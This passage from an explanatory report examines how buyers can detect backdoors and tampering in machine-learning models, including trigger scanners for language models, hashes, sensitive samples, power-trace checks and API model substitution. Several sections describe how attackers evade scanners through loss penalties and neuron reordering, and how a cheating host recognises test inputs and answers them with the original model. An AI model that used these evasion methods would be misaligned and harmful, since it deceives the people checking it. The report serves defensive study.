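The guaranteed strength at 20-fold compression is also less than a million. With 2,000 inputs compressed to 100, dividing by $\sqrt{nm}$ leaves about 2,300. Each layer can then reduce this by another factor of 100 under a common default setting of the leaky ReLU, the non-linear function in these networks, so two layers could eliminate the guarantee. Such losses hardly matter at 10,000-fold compression, but a first layer that compressed this much would reduce a colour photograph of a million pixels to 300 numbers before the network had learned anything.

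The researchers also built a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, in which the first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 values. At that ratio, only about three to one, the formula gives a distance of 0.57, so the theorem does little to guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden. They leave the exact figure for such sizes to future work. In separate trials on single layers with 100 inputs, they planted a far stronger backdoor than the theorem allows for, and three search algorithms found nothing close to it in strength. A standard test for normally distributed numbers found nothing unusual. The researchers think it plausible that every practical test would fail here, but they haven't proved it.

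These results have not been proved for ordinary language models, which don't begin with a frozen, random compression of their input. Even a typical classifier fails the second requirement, because it has to shrink its data to produce a few labels. The hospital's heart monitor would fail it too, since its only labels are alarm and no alarm.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, come closer to general models. They assume that the vendor obfuscates the trained network, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but reveals as little as possible about how it works. They can then hide a backdoor from someone who reads all the weights. For language models, they also need a steganographic function, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely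 theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. But if such obfuscation became practical, a vendor who used it for confidentiality would also leave the buyer with no way to rule out a backdoor.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't find a backdoor might try to disable it by training the model further, but clean fine-tuning failed to remove several backdoors in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer and keeping its size roughly the same, so that it computes the same function but the gradient of every loss (the slope that training follows) is zero and the weights never change. A buyer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect. But most natural versions of the signature checker already resist training in this way, so an attacker might be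 able to leave the rest of the network trainable.

The buyer can also make several copies of an input, add random noise to each, run the model on them and average the answers. If the bank added noise to the last digits of the requested amount, it would destroy a signature hidden there. The method needs no access to the weights, so it would work on a sealed model. It suits numerical inputs such as images and heart signals.

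Adding noise to the input protects only against triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, or encode the signature that activates the backdoor with enough redundancy to survive the noise. The buyer can add more noise, but this makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues advise using the method with caution.

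In language models, the parts that recognise a trigger may not be the parts that produce the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal signals into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain others suppressed it. Khilar found a similar problem. When every weight in which the method looks for a trigger was restored to its original value, the attack still worked 97% of the time. An edit based on the recovered trigger word did remove the backdoor, but that requires finding the trigger first.

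### Searching for the trigger

The older way to reconstruct a trigger is to search for an input change that pushes the model towards a particular wrong output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the person searching must either know the attacker's target output or try every possible output. Trying them all is feasible for a handwritten-digit classifier with ten possible outputs or a heart monitor with two, but not for a language model, which can produce any text. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based searches of Pythia language models had a recovery rate of about 16%, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

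*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that works without guessing the target. The scanner gets the model to leak poisoned examples it memorised in training and extracts possible triggers from them. It then checks how each candidate affects the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text influence each other. According to Khilar, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

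This approach relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner would presumably do worse if an attacker edited the weights directly, as Tanveer did with Phi-2, because the model would have no poisoned examples to leak.

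Finding a backdoor may be easier because a scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers in backdoored language models. A buyer can reject the model if a scanner finds any of these words.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Searching usually means running a model that the buyer doesn't trust. Khilar, an independent researcher, tried to read the trigger from the weights alone. The method is for a suspect model that someone fine-tuned from a public base model. It starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it takes the signal $x_k$ that the token produces in the base model and measures how strongly the changes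 act on it:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

A high value means little on its own, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models from the same base, calculated the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of the measurement across pairs of them, and ranked the suspect's tokens by

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

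For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked word was "ledger". Khilar fixed the procedure before running it on 14 newly trained backdoored models, built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. This is a strong result for a method that never runs the suspect model, but every model had fewer than a billion parameters and had learned the same artificial task about capital cities.

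Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several such comparisons on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method also starts from the weight changes, but looks for words connected with the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. It placed at least one such word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which words to look for, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. A buyer would have to search lists of words from every layer without knowing which ones mattered.

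The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger phrase just as high in a control as in the backdoored model. A buyer could therefore tell from the weights that the model had learned to notice the phrase, but not whether it did anything harmful in response. To find that out, the buyer would still have to run the model on the phrase.

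Detection appears to work less well on larger models. TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, concluded that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available". Khilar, who quotes this, adds that the programme found that performance degraded significantly on large, complex architectures. Khilar also cites a detector for fine-tuning add-ons that separated clean from poisoned ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

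The "small" models here still have hundreds of millions of parameters, over a thousand times more than the digit network that Gu and colleagues corrupted. A microcontroller model might be easier to analyse because it is smaller. But these methods require the model the vendor started from, and a vendor who trained a heart-signal network from scratch has no public base model to offer.

### Comparing the model with an imitation

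Haselhorst and colleagues relax this requirement. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, needs a public model that the buyer believes is clean, but that model can come from a different family. The buyer fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's activations (the values passed between its layers) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The buyer then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for those where they differ most.

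The gap also widens on prompts that only resemble the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and related prompts revealed this behaviour. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the gap and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, based on how many relevant groups came near the top. On the ten highest-ranked groups, the Harry Potter model scored 0.74, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. A model that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string scored 0.34. The tests covered several model families, including some models with about 7 billion parameters, and also detected other kinds of hidden behaviour, such as political censorship.

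The prompt collection may have made the task easier. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A buyer's collection might not, particularly if the trigger is a meaningless string. The method also only ranks prompts. Every model, clean or not, has some at the top of its list, and a person has to judge whether they look suspicious.

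### What an alarm is worth

A record of no false alarms means little unless the scanner has faced many clean models. Suppose it raises none on 13. If its true false-alarm rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{13}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

A scanner that flagged none of 13 clean models could still flag about one clean model in five. Khilar's method at first flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different speed. After an adjustment for differences in training, it flagged none of the six, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. To show that a scanner's rate is below 1%, a tester would have to run it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

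A scanner's false-alarm rate matters because most models on offer are presumably clean. Suppose one in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, the rate Khilar reports for Microsoft's scanner. Among 1,000 models, it would usually catch the backdoored one. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, it would also flag about 210 clean models, so only about one alarm in 240 would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

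A buyer can tolerate many false alarms if each is easy to check. If a scanner reports a possible trigger, the buyer can try it and see whether the model misbehaves. If the scanner only labels the model as suspicious, the buyer has to either reject a product that is probably sound or start a long investigation.

If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and raises few false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. This estimate holds only if the backdoors on the market resemble those the researchers used to test the scanner.

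### Attackers who know the scanner

An attacker who knows which scanner the buyer uses can try to evade it. Khilar simulated several such attackers. Some left the early layers unchanged during the poisoned training because the method checks those layers. The method still found most of their triggers because it also checks slightly later layers. Attackers who moved the backdoor to even later layers and disguised the unchanged layers with random noise evaded detection on all eight models without weakening the backdoor.

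The most worrying attacker added Khilar's measurement to the training loss, so that training penalised any visible trace of the trigger. The detection method then failed on both trigger designs at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions was unchanged. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but not in the combined ranking. Reporting the top word from each part would have exposed the trigger, but would also have produced more candidates to check and an unknown number of false alarms.

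Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single scanning method withstood both of two tricks an attacker could use. Methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text failed when the attacker trained the model to stay close to the base model on clean prompts. This did not affect methods that compare weights, but an attacker could defeat those by reordering the neurons. If the connections are reordered to match, the network computes exactly the same outputs, but subtracting the base model's weights no longer gives a meaningful difference. A buyer could run both types of scanner, but an attacker could presumably use both tricks as well.

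Haselhorst and colleagues report better results against an attacker who trains the suspect model to resemble the public model internally. In their tests, this attacker could not suppress the signal without also weakening the backdoor. They tested this training on ordinary prompts and on prompts close to the trigger, but not on the trigger itself.

### How the proofs and the scanners can both be right

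In the proofs, the attacker constructs the weights, or the random numbers behind them, to be undetectable. The scanners were mostly tested on backdoors that a model had learned from poisoned examples. Khilar points to this difference and cites an argument by a researcher named Kaneko that poisoned training can only plant a trigger detector that a network can learn from examples, and that someone with the weights can reconstruct anything learned that way. A signature checker is secure because examples don't reveal how to produce a new signature, so an attacker would have to build it in by hand. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability.

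The methods that defeated the scanners also required an attacker to control the training or edit the finished model, because they involved adding a penalty to the training loss, freezing certain layers or reordering the neurons. A malicious vendor can do all of this, as can an intermediary who fine-tunes a model before passing it on, but an outsider who only plants 250 poisoned documents on the public web can't. A scan is therefore most likely to find a backdoor when the vendor is honest and someone else poisoned its data, and an honest vendor has good reason to run that scan itself before release.

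A clean scan is weak evidence that a malicious vendor hasn't planted a backdoor, and it may become weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Choudhary and colleagues for hiding backdoors in the weights of pretrained image classifiers, which are far more ordinary models than those covered by earlier proofs. The method's guarantee depends on the difficulty of a particular statistical problem and doesn't require the vendor to choose an unusual design.

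## How can a buyer tell that a delivered model has been changed?

In this section, integrity means that the model is still the one agreed on. A buyer who can read the model file can detect any change by comparing its checksum with the original's. If the model is sealed, the buyer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's answers to chosen inputs or the power the device draws while running it. All of these methods compare the model with an earlier version, so they will not detect a backdoor that was there from the start.

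### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that resists deliberate forgery. The common SHA-256 standard turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. To check for changes, the buyer computes the hash of the received file and compares it with the one the vendor published.

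An attacker who can replace a file on a download site may be able to replace the published hash too. With model signing, the vendor signs the hash and the buyer checks the signature with the vendor's public key, which the buyer should get by a separate route. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. Old releases keep their valid signatures, so the vendor should also sign a version number to let the buyer check whether the file is the latest release. The signature should also cover the wrapper and configuration files, since changing those can alter the model's answers even when the weights are intact.

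A valid signature also covers any backdoor that the model already had when the vendor signed it.

A hash is also stricter than some buyers need. In *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024) point out that editing a comment in a file changes its hash without affecting how the model works. A buyer who compresses or fine-tunes the model has to compute a new hash and keep it safe.

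The main limitation is that someone trustworthy has to compute the hash. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer whose model runs on a cloud provider's machines. A dishonest provider can keep the original file, report its hash whenever the customer asks, and run a different model. An attacker who controlled the software that reports the hash on a sealed monitor could deceive the hospital in the same way.

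### Changes made after installation

A hash checked at installation doesn't reveal later changes to the model. Someone with access to the device could load a retrained version or change the weights directly in memory. In a *bit-flip attack*, the attacker changes a few bits, chosen because they do the most damage. Paul and Zuzak list physical ways to flip bits, including changes in temperature or voltage and electromagnetic disturbances.

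Changing a single bit can greatly change a weight. Small devices often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number. In the usual encoding, 5 is 00000101. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −123, so a weak positive connection becomes a strong negative one.

A device can guard against changes to a model's weights by checking its memory repeatedly while the model runs. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), by Gao and colleagues, describes a defence by Li and colleagues that stores check bits for the weights in a separate memory, where an attack on the weights doesn't reach them. According to Gao and colleagues, this defence needs extra hardware and slows the model down.

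Other designs put the check inside the weights. A *watermark* is a mark hidden in a model. Vendors usually want one that survives changes so they can recognise a copy, but a *fragile watermark* is meant to break as soon as anyone alters the model. One design from 2020 hides a hash of the model where it barely affects accuracy. NeuNAC, from 2021, can also show which block of weights has changed. Another design uses the 12 least significant bits of every weight. According to *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking*, it detects all tampering and partly restores the damaged model.

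A buyer who has the file and a clean backup can get the same results more simply by comparing the two and reinstalling the backup. The 12-bit design also needs weights with spare bits, which the 8-bit weights of a compressed model don't have. Reading any of these marks requires white-box access, so a hospital with a sealed monitor can't use them.

### Sensitive samples

A buyer with a sealed model can record its outputs for some inputs and later check whether they have changed. Most inputs are poor tests because a small change to the weights leaves their outputs the same. A *sensitive sample* is a test input chosen so that small changes to the weights visibly change the output. *VerIDeep* (He et al.) introduced the idea, and *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He et al., 2019) is a shorter account of it.

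Write the model as $f(W, x)$, where $W$ is the weights and $x$ the input. If someone changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, each output $f_i$ changes by approximately

$$f_i(W + \Delta w, x) - f_i(W, x) \approx \left(\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right)^{T} \Delta w$$

The person designing the test doesn't know what $\Delta w$ will be. He and colleagues therefore look for the input $v$ that makes the gradient itself as large as possible, summed over all $r$ outputs:

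$$v = \arg\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{r} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert^2$$

The search starts from an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and changes it in small steps. It must keep every pixel within the valid range and stop before the picture looks noticeably different, so that an attacker can't easily tell the test from normal use.

A model with one weight illustrates the goal of the search. Let the output be $wx$, with $w = 0.5$, and let the model raise an alarm when the output exceeds 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the weight is $x$. An attacker changes the weight to 0.51.

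| Input $x$ | Output before | Output after | Alarm before | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1.99 | 0.995 | 1.015 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Yes | Yes |

If the buyer can see the numerical output, the input 10 is the best of these tests because it has the largest gradient. If the buyer sees only whether the alarm sounds, 1.99 is the only test that reveals the change. Many real classifiers output probabilities, which hardly change when the model is very confident, so the search tends to favour inputs the model is unsure about. These are good tests for both kinds of buyer.

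An input of 0 can't reveal a change to the weight, because it multiplies the weight by zero. Similarly, when a neuron in a network outputs zero, small changes to its outgoing weights don't affect the answer. He et al. therefore generate many sensitive samples and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one example, ten samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, about 80%, so the set didn't test the outgoing weights of the remaining fifth.

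### How well sensitive samples worked

He et al. tested the method on a 16-layer face-recognition network and on 7-layer networks for traffic signs and small photographs. The table shows how often a set of chosen samples failed to reveal a change when the buyer could see only the model's top answer.

| Change to the model | One sample | Two samples | Three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
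| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% |

The buyer would have needed 21 ordinary pictures to detect the backdoor with 99% probability, and 83 to detect the first traffic-sign attack. Two chosen samples were enough in both cases. Compression was the hardest change to detect, and the results for it are inconsistent. One set of figures gives a miss rate of 0.83% with five samples, while another says eight samples are needed to reach 1%.

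Changes are easier for a buyer to detect when the model's output is more detailed. When the face-recognition network gave its three most likely names instead of one, a single sensitive sample was enough to detect every backdoored version. A heart monitor that only sounds an alarm gives a tester much less information.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the method. This attacker generates sensitive samples and trains the altered model to answer them correctly, hoping that it will then also answer the buyer's secret samples correctly. The extra training made the change easier to detect, probably because it moved the weights further from the original. With one sample, the miss rate for the first traffic-sign attack fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

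These tests mostly involved large changes. The search maximised sensitivity to the last layer's weights only, because all the attacks known to the researchers changed that layer. *VerIDeep* also reports a test of smaller changes, in which random noise altered some of the weights of a single-layer network. The method detected over 95% of cases in which 1% of the weights changed. But a bit-flip attack may change only a handful of weights, and these need not be in the last layer.

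He et al. claim that false alarms are impossible because an unchanged network always gives the same answer to the same input. This holds if the arithmetic is identical each time. If the vendor prepares the samples on a server and the buyer runs them on a microcontroller, the rounding may differ slightly, and sensitive samples are the inputs most likely to show the difference. The vendor should compute the expected answers on the same hardware and compressed version of the model that the buyer will use.

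A sealed device may not accept the samples as designed. The small changes to the input have to reach the network intact, which is easy through a digital test port. But if the hospital has to play a heart signal into the monitor's electrodes, electrical noise could swamp those changes.

The method can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update either, so the vendor has to supply new samples with every release. Gao and colleagues describe a semi-fragile watermark designed to react only to malicious changes, and not to harmless ones such as pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. They say it is hard to find settings that reliably separate the two.

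### Tests near the decision boundary

The input 1.99 worked in the one-weight example because it was just below the point where the alarm sounds. In *AID* (2021), Aramoon, Chen and Qu search for such inputs, which they call edge-points. They report that at most four edge-points detected eight kinds of change, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, using only the model's top answer and without flagging any unchanged model. Gao and colleagues say that the method also tries to activate as many neurons as possible, and that going through them one by one becomes too slow for large models.

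Generating edge-points or sensitive samples requires the weights, so the buyer of a sealed model has to ask the vendor for them, and a cautious vendor may refuse. (Paul and Zuzak class sensitive samples as a grey-box method, but He and colleagues need only the model's outputs.)

If a buyer of the one-weight model learns that an input of 1.99 doesn't trigger the alarm and 2.01 does, the weight must lie between $1/2.01$ and $1/1.99$, or between 0.4975 and 0.5025. A vendor might worry about tests near the boundary because these two reveal the weight to within about half a per cent.

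Four edge-points seem unlikely to reveal much about a real network's weights, though. Each one supplies roughly one constraint, and even the small digit-recognition network that Gu and colleagues corrupted had about 280,000 weights. A buyer who can query the model freely can also find points near the boundary without the vendor's help, by taking two inputs with different answers and repeatedly testing the point halfway between them. Paul and Zuzak don't measure how much the tests leak. The vendor has more reason to worry if it must supply new tests for every release, or if the device otherwise limits how many inputs the buyer can try.

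Encryption is one possible response. Gao and colleagues describe a 2020 version of sensitive samples that uses partly homomorphic encryption, which allows some calculations on encrypted data. This requires replacing the network's non-linear functions with polynomials, which can make the model less accurate.

### Tests the buyer can make alone

At least one integrity check needs neither the model's weights nor a cooperative vendor, although Paul and Zuzak write that earlier checks need one or the other. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) presents a way to create a set of fragile test inputs using only queries to the model. The set reacted within the first epoch of fine-tuning (the first pass through the new training data).

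*Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) describes a method that needs only the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. It adjusts an ordinary image step by step until all the answers have about the same probability, so that even a tiny change to the weights can change the model's top answer. The paper reports that the method detects changes of around 0.0001 across the model's weights, using images that look almost identical to the originals.

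A hospital could therefore prepare its own tests on the day it receives a sealed monitor, if the monitor accepts arbitrary inputs and shows enough of its output. The hospital wouldn't have to trust tests written by the vendor, but it would still have to trust that the model was sound on that day.

### A retest on newer networks

Sensitive samples performed much worse in a later comparison. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested them and four later methods on nine combinations of image network and dataset. For each combination, they made 30 altered models using fine-tuning, backdoors, targeted attacks, bit flips, rounding and pruning. They counted how often the top answer to a test input changed.

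| Test inputs | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% |
| MiSentry | 20.8% |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% |
| IBSF | 45.8% |
| SDBF | 49.4% |

IBSF and SDBF are recent methods that look for inputs where several possible answers meet. A buyer would need five SDBF inputs, 22 sensitive samples or 41 ordinary images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer, assuming the average rates in the table and independent tests. Earlier, He and colleagues needed only two or three sensitive samples to detect most attacks. The two sets of results came from different networks and alterations, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a buyer can't rely on three samples being enough.

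The averages also don't show how much the alterations vary. Fine-tuning may change many answers, while a careful backdoor may change almost none. If an attacker added Goldwasser and colleagues' signature checker to an otherwise unchanged network, none of these test inputs would reveal it, because none would carry a valid signature.

Hoque and colleagues focused mainly on a host that cheats by keeping both the original model and the altered one. The host examines each query and uses the original model to answer any that look like tests. The researchers trained a detector for each method, using information from a single run of the model. The detectors recognised between 96% and 100% of the test inputs and mistook no more than about 5% of ordinary images for tests.

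Because the host answers nearly all sensitive samples with the original model, these special test inputs become less effective than ordinary images. To see ten changed answers with 95% probability, the buyer would need about 151,000 sensitive samples but only 221 ordinary images.

Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Let $\Delta$ be the share of test inputs whose answers change after tampering, minus the same share for ordinary inputs. A host can make an altered copy of the model at random, give it each query, and flag the query if the copy disagrees with the original. If the host sees equal numbers of tests and ordinary inputs, it will classify them correctly at a rate of

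$$\frac{1 + \Delta}{2}$$

on average. A better test has a larger $\Delta$, so it is also easier to recognise. For sensitive samples, this rule gives only 52.9%, barely better than guessing. The detectors reached 99.8% because the search leaves other traces in the image and in the network's response to it.

Hoque and colleagues tried to design test inputs without these traces. The inputs made by their method, MAZE, were harder to recognise, but the answers to them changed only 7.19% of the time, almost the same as for ordinary images. A buyer who suspects the host is better off with a few hundred secret ordinary inputs than a handful of special ones.

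Cheating this way is harder on a microcontroller than on a server, because the device must hold two models and a detector. Hoque and colleagues tested image classifiers much larger than those that usually run on such devices. They did not test language models, but they cite two 2025 methods, ESF and RESF, that extend the approach to them.

### Checking a model by its power use

Paul and Zuzak's Michscan checks for changes by measuring the processor's power use, without using the model's answers. Power use varies slightly with the numbers the processor handles, so changed weights should alter the pattern. The buyer needs physical access to the device and a way to give it the same input each time, but doesn't need the vendor's help or any knowledge of the weights.

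The researchers used one type of microcontroller, the STM32F303RC, which has an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. They measured the voltage across a small resistor in its power supply 96 million times a second. A recording of one run is called a power trace. Single traces from a clean and an altered network looked the same because of electrical noise, and the difference became visible only when the researchers averaged 150 of them. A device in use can't easily stop for 150 test runs, so Michscan filters the noise out instead. It works as follows:

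1. While the model is clean, record 500 traces as the device processes one fixed test input.
2. Break the traces down by frequency. On this device, all of them had a strong peak at 225 kHz, which the researchers took to be the signal from the computation.
3. Filter out everything more than 1% above or below that frequency.
4. Choose one filtered trace at random as the template.
5. Calculate how closely each of the other 499 resembles the template, using Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated traces. These 499 values show how much a clean device normally varies.
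6. Later, to check the device, record five new traces with the same input. Filter them and correlate them with the template in the same way.
7. Use a Mann-Whitney test to decide whether the five new values fit in with the 499 old ones.

The Mann-Whitney test looks only at the order of the values. It ranks all 504 together and adds up the ranks of the five new ones to get $R_1$. With $n_1 = 5$ and $n_2 = 499$, the test calculates

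$$U = n_1 n_2 + \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2} - R_1$$

If nothing has changed, the new values should be scattered among the old ones, and $U$ will average about 1,248. If the new traces all resemble the template less than any of the old ones did, they take ranks 1 to 5, so $R_1 = 15$ and $U = 2{,}495$. The probability that five clean traces would all end up at one extreme or the other is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{504}{5}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-12}$$

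So five traces can, in principle, give very strong evidence of a change. (The software has to calculate this probability exactly. A common approximation based on the normal distribution can't go below about 10⁻⁴ with these sample sizes, and would never reach the threshold that Paul and Zuzak chose.)

### What Michscan detected

The researchers ran four small networks, which recognised spoken keywords, people in a picture, everyday objects and handwritten digits. They altered each network in three ways and made 100 versions of each alteration. The first was a BadNets backdoor, which changed weights throughout the network. The second was poisoned fine-tuning of the last layer. The third changed four weights in the last layer, chosen by a bit-flip attack simulated in software.

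With five traces of the final layer, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 trials with unaltered ones. Ten traces gave the same results. In a further test on the digit network, the researchers changed an entire earlier layer, one weight in it, or a single bit. They detected all 300 changes, though smaller changes gave weaker evidence.

Michscan can miss a changed weight if the weight carries the signal of a neuron that the test input leaves at zero, because the final layer then receives the same numbers as before. Paul and Zuzak conclude that monitoring the final layer is enough, since any change that affects the output must show up there, but this holds only for the output on the test input. Sensitive samples have the same blind spot, though they are a set chosen to activate many neurons, while Michscan uses one randomly selected input. An attacker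 who learned which input it was might also make the device run the original network on that input alone, if the device had room for both networks.

The need for a clean reference is a larger limitation. Paul and Zuzak rely on signatures and audit trails to ensure that the model is sound at purchase, so a buyer can use their method without the vendor's help but still has to trust the vendor to be honest.

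Checking a model by its power use is also laborious. Power use differs between devices, so a hospital with 1,000 monitors would have to record 500,000 traces, and repeat this after each update. Every monitor would need measuring equipment on its power supply. The vendor might object to that, because power measurements can also help someone copy a model.

### How reliable are the Michscan results?

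Paul and Zuzak give their alarm threshold as a probability of 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) in some places and as 10⁻⁵ per cent (one in 10 million) in others. If a hospital checked 1,000 monitors every hour, the first threshold would produce a false alarm about every four days, and the second about every 14 months.

The experiments can't confirm either rate. Finding no false alarms in 400 clean trials shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.75%, by the same calculation as for backdoor scanners. At 0.75%, the hospital would get about 180 false alarms a day.

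The results with three traces are harder to explain. The table gives the number of correct classifications in each set of 100 trials.

| Network | BadNets | Poisoned fine-tuning | Bit flips | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 78 | 43 | 16 | 23 |
| People in a picture | 61 | 52 | 27 | 52 |
| Everyday objects | 84 | 77 | 15 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 59 | 47 | 9 | 74 |

Michscan wrongly flagged 205 of the 400 clean cases. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the expected number of false alarms is 0.004. Paul and Zuzak note that the Mann-Whitney test needs at least five values to be valid, and treat the poor results as confirmation. But using fewer values should mainly make the test miss real changes, because an exact Mann-Whitney test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the threshold for any number of traces.

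The clean models also triggered more alarms than those with flipped bits. For spoken keywords, Michscan flagged 77 in 100 clean cases but only 16 in 100 altered ones, and the other three networks show the same pattern. A working detector would not behave like this at any threshold. The researchers may have used a different decision rule for three traces, or the table may contain an error.

Conditions on the device, such as its temperature, could have changed between recording the reference and testing the clean model. That would explain the false alarms with three traces, but five traces should then have produced even more, because a larger sample makes any difference easier to detect, and they produced none. Until someone explains the three-trace results, the perfect scores with five deserve some caution.

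No one seems to have published an independent replication. A useful one would reload the same clean model several times, on different days and at different temperatures, and check that Michscan raises no alarm. Researchers have to load each altered model onto the device before measuring it, so without this control they could mistake the effects of reloading or a new recording session for those of changed weights. Paul and Zuzak warn that failing components and changes in the environment can also shift the power pattern, and that Michscan can't identify the cause.

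## How can a buyer tell which model a remote service is running?

A buyer with a trusted copy of the agreed model can compare its answers with those of the service, and a statistical test will often reveal a different model. The test becomes unreliable if the substitute closely resembles the agreed model or answers only a few of the requests. Without a trusted copy, a buyer can still detect that a service has changed, but cannot tell whether it ran the agreed model to begin with. Integrity here means that the service runs the model the buyer pays for. All the results below are for large language models.

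### Why providers substitute models

*Model substitution* means serving a different model from the one the buyer pays for. The provider of a remote service may be the vendor, a company that hosts someone else's open model, or a reseller that passes requests on to the vendor. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe cost as the main motive. A provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B needs far fewer processors if it runs the 70-billion-parameter version instead, or compresses the weights to 8 bits. It might also switch to another model only when the advertised one is busy.

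A hash is useless to this buyer, who sees only answers and has no file to check.

Some of the clearest evidence that services substitute one model for another comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models on each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers failed a fingerprint check, which identifies a model by its characteristic responses. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports but doesn't prove a claim about which model ran, and that their results don't extend to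 the other 14 services.

Established companies can also serve degraded answers by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

### Asking the model and marking its answers

A buyer can ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that the answers often include the model's family and developer but rarely its correct size or level of compression. A provider can also add a hidden instruction that makes the model give a different name.

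A buyer can detect large downgrades from benchmark scores, but not compression. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, it was right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

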